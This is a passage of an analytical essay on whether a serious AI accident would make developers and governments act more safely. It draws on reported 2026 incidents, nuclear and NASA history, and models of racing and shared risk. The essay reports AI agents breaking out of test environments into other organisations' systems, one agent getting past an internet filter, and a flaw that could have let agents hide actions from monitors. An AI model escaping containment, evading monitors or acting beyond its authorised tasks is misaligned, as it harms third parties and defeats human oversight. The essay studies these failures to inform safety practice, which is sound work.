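| Hugging Face, July | Separating tests from shared systems, acting on warnings | Yes | 9 days | Victim the same day, public the next |
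| Medicare portal, June | Live monitoring, limits on websites, prompt notice | Probably | Up to 54 days | 29 days to the agency, about six weeks to the public |
| New South Wales, reported in the autumn | Limits on websites | Probably | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours of the break-in |
| German wiki and similar sites, May to July | Enforcing the ban on posting | Mostly | The wiki's moderator noticed during the edits | Outsiders made it public in September |
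| 55 websites, March to September | Live monitoring | Partly | Up to almost seven months, by outsiders | The outsiders published within days |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Checking the test environment | Yes | Up to about four months | Public on 30 July |

Most of the long delays happened because developers were slow to notice the incidents. The Medicare incident is the clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and delaying before telling the victim. A law requiring prompt disclosure would have helped there, but a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not speed up the discovery itself. Without a duty to monitor, such a law could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

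### The developers' defence

OpenAI's defence is that the Hugging Face agents were taking a test for dangerous abilities. It had switched off some safeguards because it could not measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to attack anything. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. When OpenAI later gave agents the instructions and software that its customers' agents have, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold in some experiments.

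Developers need to test what their models can do before criminals find out, and banning these tests would leave everyone more ignorant. The experiments are also some evidence that OpenAI's products are less dangerous to its customers than the July incident might suggest.

But ExploitGym measured whether agents could exploit flaws in assigned software, not whether they would leave the test, and nobody was watching closely enough to see them leave. OpenAI could have watched the model closely while its safeguards were off and still measured its full ability, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not make the agent any worse at the test.

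The defence also does not fit the other cases well. The Medicare agent was looking up health spending, and the agents on the wikis were answering research questions. Reports differ on whether the Medicare run was training or a test, but no one had asked that agent to break into anything.

The developers also correctly point out that the damage was limited. OpenAI told Reuters that its review found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. No public record contradicts that account.

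Two things limited the damage at Hugging Face, and neither was a safeguard of OpenAI's. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they took what seemed useful for that and had no reason to destroy anything. Then Hugging Face's staff cut them off. If deleting a company's records had seemed to the agents like a way to improve their scores, OpenAI's containment would not have stopped them from reaching those records.

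OpenAI calls the July incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That exact combination may be rare, but agents had been sharing notes since May, and other developers' agents got out in other ways. The British count also suggests that unsanctioned actions are not very rare.

### Ordinary failures at well-funded companies

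These incidents partly support the view that competence would prevent an AI Chernobyl. Someone set up a test wrongly, staff let a test continue after an alarm, and a warning about a government website went to a general inbox. These are mundane failures that managers in other hazardous industries would recognise. In most cases, one of the eight listed practices would have stopped the incident or kept it small.

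The same facts undermine the assumption that developers will be competent. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest AI companies, employ many safety and security specialists, and have warned about this kind of behaviour for years, so they did not lack money or knowledge. OpenAI's failure was one of safety culture, because it had a working monitor for its coding agents but had not extended it to the agents it was training to be unusually persistent.

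The richest developers run the most agents and the most capable ones, so they have more opportunities for an incident. They have also published more, and outside researchers pay more attention to them. Their incidents therefore don't show that they are the most careless. A small developer with no incidents on record may be careful, or it may never have searched its logs. OpenAI's own record would have looked nearly clean in June.

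Some of the changes the developers made afterwards are encouraging. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a suspicious activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, and it is building tools that would end a test if nobody answers. Under such a rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents had broken into another company, although industries where one mistake can kill people have long used the same idea.

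## Whether an accident would change behaviour

Many people expect an AI Chernobyl to frighten developers and governments into precautions they had put off, as the July break-in did at OpenAI on a much smaller scale. An accident can lead to three different changes: engineers can repair the fault that caused it, the organisation can change its habits, and governments can change the rules.

After an accident, repairs usually come first, because nobody wants to defend a fault that has just killed people. The RBMK's designers announced repairs within about six weeks of the Chernobyl explosion. But a repair protects only against the fault it removes. Better habits, such as stopping a test when an alarm goes off, can also protect against faults that nobody has found yet, though only in the organisation that adopts them. Rules tend to take longest, but they also apply to developers who had no accident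 and see no reason to change.

### What organisations learn from failure

Rocket launches are a good place to study whether accidents change behaviour, because rockets fail often and failures are hard to hide. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used the record of orbital launches to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing again. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, which suggests that they didn't improve through practice alone. What they learned from failures also faded more slowly, and the size of a failure affected how much they learned.

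The record of rocket launches gives some reason to hope that AI developers would learn from an accident, but it may overstate how much organisations learn from failure. Organisations whose rockets keep failing may run out of money and stop launching, so those that continue are partly the ones that were able to learn.

Madsen illustrated the finding with two space shuttle flights. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. NASA counted the flight as a success, and there was little follow-up. Two flights later, foam broke off again and hit Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. This time NASA grounded the shuttles, and investigators made 29 recommendations.

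Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested this tendency in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw to save time. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the ending varied: the mission succeeded, the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, or the mission failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

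In further experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew the rover had survived such weather before were more willing to drive, because the risk felt smaller to them.

Some of that is sound reasoning, since surviving a danger is evidence that the danger is small. But it is a mistake to count only the outcome. Suppose a developer thinks its containment is equally likely to be good, with agents getting out in 1% of tests, or bad, with agents getting out in 20%. Suppose also that one escape in ten does severe harm in either case. Now suppose an agent gets out and harms no one.

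The same near miss can raise or lower the estimated probability that the containment is bad, depending on whether people record the escape or only the absence of severe harm. The chance of a harmless escape is 0.9% if the containment is good and 18% if it is bad, so seeing one should raise the estimate from 50% to 95%. A manager who records only that the test ended without severe harm would compare the chances of that outcome, 99.9% with good containment and 98% with bad, and would lower the estimate slightly, to 49.5%.

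### Seventeen years at NASA

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 gave NASA a clear lesson. Seven people died on live television, and a presidential commission explained why. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the booster joints. The shuttles flew another 110 missions before retiring in 2011, and none was lost to a joint failure.

The changes in habits did not last as well. On the commission's advice, NASA set up a safety office outside the shuttle programme. But after Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 17 years after Challenger, investigators found that the people responsible for safety still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who feared that foam had damaged the wing asked for pictures of it, but managers refused. The investigators saw so many similarities between the two accidents that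 they called a chapter of their report "From Challenger to Columbia".

NASA flew 87 successful flights between the two losses, which was enough for it to drift again in the way Vaughan had described. Anyone who had judged NASA three years after Challenger would probably have concluded that it had learned its lesson, and they would have been right about the joints.

An AI developer could follow the same course more quickly, because the staff and the model involved in the accident may both be gone within a couple of years.

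### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that could lead people to act before a worse one. Safety researchers have long disagreed about whether governments would act on one. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) used Covid as a test case. Some laboratories make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Few scientists do this work and it earns almost nothing, so governments could restrict it far more easily than AI. Yet after a pandemic that killed millions and may have started in a laboratory, governments kept funding it. Soares concluded that people should not count on governments to manage something much harder.

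He considered the reply that the advisers who understood the danger were still too junior in 2020 and would have more influence by the time AI caused a crisis. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Covid is also only one case, and governments have acted on other dangers, even if their record with laboratories is poor. They spent heavily on the millennium bug before it had done any damage, and in the 1990s the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union.

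The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc (2022) answered the Covid argument in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a reply to the writer David Chapman posted four months before Soares made the argument. lc argued that Covid had no obvious culprit, whereas an AI disaster would have one. Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, but there was a company and an industry to blame, and the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. If the media could blame an AI laboratory for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to punish it. lc expected a response like the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with new agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country".

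A response on that scale could still be a bad one. The safety researcher Rob Bensinger commented that an accident would not suddenly make a civilisation that was failing at AI safety handle it well, and lc agreed. Bensinger thought an accident might speed up the development of powerful AI as easily as slow it down. Another commenter feared that Congress would unintentionally outlaw some of the most promising safety work.

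A commenter called Bucky added that a large disaster would probably bring strict rules, but that small ones were more likely and would not bring them. Bucky also pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns on its own territory by banning reactors. Banning AI agents would not protect it in the same way, because an agent running in another country can still break into its computers.

lc's prediction also depends on the public knowing whom to blame. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Experts disagree about whether an AI, a terrorist or a fault set it off, and by the time there is a fairly convincing case that it was an AI, the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which AI did it. An AI Chernobyl is traceable to AI by definition, so it would meet lc's condition. Many other disasters involving AI might not.

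### Drawing the wrong lesson

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that any warning is unmistakable. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, he writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He uses the term only for events in which nothing bad happened, and any such event can also be evidence that the danger is exaggerated. His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out the threats, so users made songs and jokes about them, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Branwen expects early attempts at deception by AI to look equally clumsy and therefore harmless.

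His argument is about near misses, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support it. A week without wages or card payments would be different, because no one would need persuading that something bad had happened. People could still disagree about the cause and what to do next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss that problem in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might answer that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better one for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that it needed to be more intelligent so that it could not be tricked. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may be too cynical.

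They also doubt that developers could learn what went wrong. NASA's engineers understood every component of Apollo 1. After a fire killed its crew on the launch pad in 1967, they traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and built a safer spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

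Accidents can teach developers much more about containment than about the agents themselves. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators could trace the agents' route through OpenAI's network almost message by message, and OpenAI could close it. But nobody could find a particular part of the model that explained why the agents were willing to take that route.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small disaster might lead to a strong response if people in government already have a plan. The United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. People who have a proposal ready can use a crisis to advance it, whether or not it is a good one.

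### A disaster as the best case

At least one head of an AI company reportedly hopes for this effect. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, on his private conversations with the heads of AI companies. One told him the scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would make governments regulate. Several others had said they wished they could stop.

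The story is second-hand, and Russell did not name the executive. It also supports his own argument for regulation. But it is plausible, because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, and a law would avoid this by stopping every company at once.

The executive was comparing such a disaster with something worse, presumably the loss of human control over AI, rather than with a future without an accident. Even so, the plan works only if the accident comes before the greater danger, people blame AI for it, and the rules that follow address the right problem. Even if each of these were as likely as not, the plan would usually fail, and people might suffer the disaster and get little protection in return.

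An executive who thinks a disaster would be worthwhile if it led to regulation could also ask for regulation without waiting for a disaster. Asking might not work, but it would not kill anyone. Some executives asked publicly in the autumn of 2026.

### Learning or retreat after nuclear accidents

Nuclear power provides the best evidence of what a technological disaster does to an industry. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) cites a statistical analysis associating Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. Countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it.

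Other causes can contribute to an association of this kind. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and by 1979 they had almost stopped ordering new ones. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs were rising. Three Mile Island could not have caused the fall in orders before 1979, though it may well have led utilities to cancel projects that were already in trouble. France still completed dozens of reactors in the 1980s. The accidents were probably an important cause of the decline, but lc's account leaves out too much by attributing it entirely to the accident and the activists.

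To see whether anyone learned to run reactors more safely, one has to look at the plants that kept operating, since a fall in construction does not show this. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Part of the gain came from shorter refuelling stops, but a plant can run that much only if it rarely breaks down. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an industry body that inspected plants and compared them with each other. Chernobyl led operators from around the world, including the Soviet Union, to set up a similar association in 1989.

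The nuclear industry learned to run its existing reactors better, and most countries also built far fewer new ones. Halving either the number of reactors or the accident rate per reactor halves the expected number of accidents. But a country that builds no new reactors keeps relying on its old designs. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had been running since the 1970s.

Retreat would also be harder to sustain with AI than with nuclear power. When a country closes its reactors, nobody else can run them, but if one developer stops training agents, its customers can go to another, and the total number of agents may hardly fall. Lessons from an accident would spread more easily than a retreat, because every developer can copy a better way of sealing a test environment if the first one publishes it.

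### Fear of an overreaction

More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. CNAS cited these figures in an article published by Just Security, warning that one large AI disaster could have a similar effect and lead to rules that hold back medical research and let China overtake the United States. The article also blames Germany's dependence on Russian fuel on the closure of the country's 17 reactors.

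The article proposes modest oversight before an accident happens. The government would keep its technical experts, test advanced models, collect reports of AI incidents in one place and agree with companies on who does what in an emergency. These measures would be useful even to someone who does not share the fear of overregulation. But the article assumes that light oversight would be enough to prevent the disaster. If it were not, stricter rules might have done less harm than the disaster, even if they seemed burdensome beforehand.

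AI companies are preparing for the backlash too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that the companies' planners assumed in October that the Democrats would gain power in the November elections and would try to shut down AI quickly after a disaster. They also expected this to be difficult. Many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on spending on data centres, and anyone can already download open-weight models, which no law can recall.

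Existing proposals include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory off switch. The off switch has support in both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. The companies are preparing mostly by explaining AI to members of Congress. Curi reports that executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to influence the bills Congress would turn to after a disaster.

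Here the industry that the rules would govern is applying the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares drew from Iraq. This is not necessarily sinister, since Congress would write better rules with technical advice. Still, companies that have spent a year briefing legislators will have a large advantage in the first weeks after an accident. If nobody else has a draft ready, the companies' draft is likely to become the starting point. An industry can also prepare for public anger without making an accident less likely, and that preparation competes with accident prevention for executives' time.

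The response to an accident may depend as much on the public mood as on the accident itself. Fortune (2026) notes that when Hinton gave his warning in May 2023, ChatGPT was only a few months old and there was no popular anger to build on. It places the turning point in about February 2026. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that by September, AI companies' worst fear was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. An accident that would have seemed like an odd computer fault in 2023 could now start a political crisis.

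### What developers did after July

The break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss, so by Dillon and Tinsley's findings its lessons should have been easy to ignore. OpenAI had largely ignored the smaller warnings in May and June. Once the July break-in became public, it and Anthropic both did much more:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. |
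| 31 August | Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. |
| 12 September | Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. |
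| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. |
| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models. |

The dates in August come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and a report by Axios. The Press Trust of India described the incident of 20 September. Reuters repeated the Wall Street Journal's report on the shelved model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

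Amodei's essay called for embedded evaluators, coordination among developers on how fast they advance, and cooperation among governments worldwide. Anthropic could carry out only the first immediately, because a company can admit evaluators on its own.

The incident of 20 September is the most useful evidence on the list because it happened just two months after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done at Hugging Face, when the company had rarely had more reason to be careful. OpenAI had repaired the fault that caused the first accident by cutting agents off from the shared software store they had used in the summer, but this agent found another way out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error. OpenAI had not yet learned to check every environment before starting a run.

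OpenAI responded much better in September than in June, when staff let a test continue after an alarm. This time it stopped the run, made the incident public within days and extended the pause to other work. Before resuming, it barred internet access during training and had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed them. This is better than only fixing the flaw behind the last incident, because it can catch other flaws before they cause one.

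One of the flaws was in Brotli, a program that much of the web uses to compress data. Its programmers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. Months later they still had not released a new version with the correction, so users remained unprotected.

Outside evaluators also proved useful. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. Such a review is incomplete unless the evaluators can also check the repairs.

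The pauses were short. The first lasted two weeks, and the one in September lasted between six and eleven days. Shelving a model was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI, and it is the strongest sign of a change in priorities, because the company gave up a planned release over behaviour in its own tests, before anyone outside had been harmed. It may also have feared how regulators and customers would react to a third incident. That motive would be less admirable but just as effective while the attention lasted.

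Governments changed less than the companies did. The September White House accord was voluntary, and Congress had passed no comprehensive law by December. After the July incident, CNAS published a second article, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*. In 2025, CNAS had worried that the government would do too much after an accident.

The events of 2026 count against the strongest pessimism about near misses, because two leading developers gave up time and money after an accident that had done little damage. They fit the research on rocket launches better, since a big public failure changed behaviour after a series of quiet ones had not. But the failure embarrassed a company publicly. Most near misses are known only to a developer's own staff, and nobody can tell from this case how developers would respond to those.

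Five months is also too short to show that the new habits prevent accidents. Suppose serious escapes had been happening twice a year on average, and the reforms halved that rate. The chance of five months without one would be 66% with the reforms and 43% without them. Even if OpenAI's five months had been perfect, which they were not, someone who initially gave the reforms a 50% chance of working should now be only 60% confident that they work.

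Better evidence would come from what the developers do once the subject is out of the news. If the embedded evaluators still have full access in 2028, and a developer delays a profitable model because of an alarm that no outsider would have heard about, the change will have outlasted the embarrassment. It might still not last. NASA's reforms would have passed a similar test in 1988, when the agency was still holding back launches to be sure of the new joints, but it lost Columbia fifteen years later.

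## Whether careless developers would carry on regardless

The claim that careless developers would carry on after an AI Chernobyl starts from the developers that paused in 2026, which already employed safety specialists and had warned for years about agents misbehaving. A developer that has no safety team and thinks the danger is exaggerated might learn nothing from the same events. The organisations that learn from an accident are mainly those that were already willing to, but the total risk depends mainly on the others.

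### Where most of the risk lies

Suppose that an industry has six developers. Four are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing an accident in any year. Two are careless, and each has a 10% chance. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one accident in a year is

1 − 0.99^4 × 0.90^2 = 22%.

| What changes | Chance of an accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 21% |
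| The four careful developers become perfect | 19% |
| One careless developer closes | 14% |
| The two careless developers halve their risk | 13% |
| The two careless developers become as careful as the rest | 6% |

If only the careful developers respond to an accident, the total hardly changes.

The same numbers also support a good argument against the claim. The two careless developers would cause about five in six accidents, so the accident will probably happen to a developer that badly needs the lesson. Whether that developer reforms completely or goes out of business, the yearly chance of an accident falls to about 14%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the other careless developer, whose managers can decide that their competitor was unlucky and may also gain its customers.

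The example assumes that all six developers are about the same size. If each careful developer ran ten times as many agents, and its risk grew in proportion, its yearly chance of an accident would also be about 10%, and the four careful developers would cause about two-thirds of the accidents. The known break-ins of 2026 happened at large developers with many agents. Careless developers therefore account for most of the risk only if they also run capable agents on a large scale.

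### Why carelessness can pay

Managers can neglect safety without being stupid or wicked. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows how one company's precautions can lose value because another company takes none.

Their main example is two airlines that pass luggage to each other. Each can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen bags that arrive from the other airline. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that one of its bags causes the same loss. The chances are absurdly high to keep the arithmetic simple. Screening costs 185. Each airline's expected cost is then:

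| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It screens** | 185 | 285 |
| **It does not screen** | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, an airline saves 15 overall by screening too. If the other does not, screening costs 5 more than it saves, because a bomb transferred from the other airline may destroy the plane anyway and the model counts only one loss. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Both would prefer that both screen, but neither can bring that about alone.

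The problem is worse where one failure can harm everyone. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a computer network, in which a virus on one machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers, protecting a machine is worth 180 if one other machine is unprotected, but only about 77 if nine others are. AI developers share a reputation in much the same way, so a developer that expects a competitor to turn the public against the whole industry has less reason to pay for its own precautions.

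In this model, a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would persuade both airlines to screen, and after that neither would want to stop. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes the same point about apartment blocks, where nobody has a reason to remove the sprinklers once every flat has them. A serious accident might have the same effect as the fine.

But it would not work on everyone. If screening costs one airline 210 because its equipment is old, and its own expected loss is only 200, it will not screen even if the other airline does. A careless developer could be in this position permanently. The calculation also leaves out the public's losses. If an escaped agent stops a country's payments, most of the loss falls on people unconnected with the developer, so the developer's own loss may be far too small to justify the precautions.

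Making the developer pay for all the damage would correct this, if a court could establish who caused it. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that courts can do so cheaply. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators took many months to work out which bag had held it and where the bag had come from. Tracing an AI agent might be quicker if its developer has kept the logs and hands them over.

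Competition gives developers a second reason to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their set-up. Several developers race to build a powerful system. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster. Safety takes time, so a developer's speed is its capability minus s, and the fastest wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. Here e, for enmity, measures how much a developer minds losing.

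If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the result takes three steps:

1. Say that the leader is ahead by d in capability and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − d.
2. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. It stays behind only if s is no greater than d/e.
3. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d is larger than e.

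If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and its rivals would get nothing from losing (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the rivals would still get half the value of winning (e = 0.5), the chance is 60%. With no lead, the winner takes no precautions.

These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the race in the model happens once, has a single winner and ends in a disaster that harms everyone equally. An AI Chernobyl would not end the competition, and the developer responsible would probably suffer more than its rivals. The model omits this reason to be careful. It is still useful for showing that safety depends on the size of the lead, so even a developer that wants to be careful may feel unable to do so when the race is close.

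*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar in people. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a game have much less at stake than a company, but the finding suggests that an accident would have the least effect on developers who are behind.

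In a newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can keep racing forever if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high. An accident that convinced every developer that the risk was high might therefore end the race. Fudenberg and Koh also found that holding back is harder for firms when they can hide what their systems can do, as AI developers can.

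### How unequal care is now

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They graded each company against fixed standards, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The institute then averaged the grades.

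Anthropic got the highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed. The companies differ most on practices that matter for accidents. In risk assessment, three got a C+ and four got an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

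The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company tests its models for some dangerous abilities, but it has no procedure connecting a bad result to the decision to release. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, the document in which a developer says which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

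These grades measure what companies disclose better than they measure how likely those companies are to have an accident. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The panel included well-known critics of the industry, such as Stuart Russell. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest, but their agents broke into other organisations' computers that year, and at least one company with a C+ had left a test environment open to the internet.

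Still, secrecy doesn't easily explain xAI's missing safety team and procedure, since a company that had them would benefit from telling its customers. Since the previous edition, Meta had also risen from sixth to fourth in the rankings, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Neither change followed an AI Chernobyl, so a developer can evidently become more or less careful without one.

Meanwhile, careful developers were weakening their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the index's reviewers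 as finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such commitments.

Anthropic's condition is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, since a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The six-developer example also gives the company an argument, because if one careful developer stops, the yearly chance of an accident falls only from 22% to 21%. If its customers then move to a careless competitor and raise that competitor's chance from 10% to 12%, the overall chance rises to 23%.

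The argument is reasonable for a single company but bad for the industry, because every developer can use it to justify continuing while the others do. It also applies only to stopping work altogether. Sealing a test environment is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, and it is useful whatever competitors do. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training that August, so the weaker pledge did not rule out pausing, but nobody can now hold the company to a promise to do so.

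### Models that nobody can recall

Even a developer that learns its lesson cannot apply that lesson to an open-weight model it has already released. Developers of closed models run them on their own computers or a partner's, so they can add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it.

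The security firm Genians found that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had set up three systems for running language models on its own computers, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The systems work offline, so no developer sees the group's questions or can refuse to answer them.

The thefts from South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 are a better-known but less clear case of misuse. From late September, an attacker took data on more than 67,000 people from seven financial firms, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The data included names, identity numbers, incomes and loan limits. The head of South Korea's financial regulator said there was no sign that the data could be used directly for unauthorised payments.

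The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates security testing and relies on other companies' models. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists the models that the security firm CrowdStrike identified: DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which are open-weight, and xAI's Grok 4.6, which is closed. But according to *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller rather than by downloading it. If so, whoever was running the model could have cut him off.

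ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October and said it would release no more versions, The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports. But Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* points out that copies people had already downloaded remain in circulation. It also reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers thinks the attacker had fairly limited skills and probably could not have managed the campaign without AI.

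A criminal can choose among models, so he needs only one whose owner will not or cannot stop him. Better filters at careful companies therefore protect the public much less than you would expect from those companies' market share.

Open-weight models do not necessarily make precautions useless, for two reasons. A downloaded model does not become more capable on its own, though programs like ARTEX can get more out of it. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July, so banning them would hinder security work as well as research.

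Potential victims can also protect themselves, whether or not developers learn to be more careful. The South Korean attacker avoided the banks' core systems and looked for weaker ones used by staff, contractors and loan agents. Officials blamed weak authentication and companies that kept too much data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Shinhan Bank took about 15 hours to notice its breach, Hana Bank 42 and KB Kookmin Bank 68. Three of the country's largest banks had spent about $92 million on information security the year before, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failings.

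### Chernobyl's other reactors

The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's three other reactors after the explosion. Units 1 and 2 were running again before the end of 1986. Unit 3, which shared a building with the wrecked reactor, restarted in December 1987 and ran until December 2000. Russia was still running several reactors of the same type, the RBMK, forty years after the accident.

RBMK reactors kept running after the Chernobyl explosion, but their designers modified the core and the emergency shutdown. By a rough count, RBMKs had run for 80 reactor-years before the explosion and have run for more than 400 since, without another accident of that kind. If the old rate of one accident in 80 reactor-years had continued, the chance of no such accident since would be less than 1%. But a single accident is a poor guide to the old rate. If the rate was one in 200, the chance would be about 14%.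 The record is good evidence that the changes worked, but not proof.

The repairs reached every plant because one state owned them all and could order changes even where local managers saw no need. No government or company has that power over the world's AI developers.

Outsiders later persuaded two countries to close their RBMKs. Both countries wanted something that the outsiders could withhold. The European Union made closing the two reactors at Ignalina a condition of Lithuania's membership, and Lithuania shut them in 2004 and 2009. Ukraine agreed to close Chernobyl's last reactor after Western governments offered money.

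### Inspectors from rival companies

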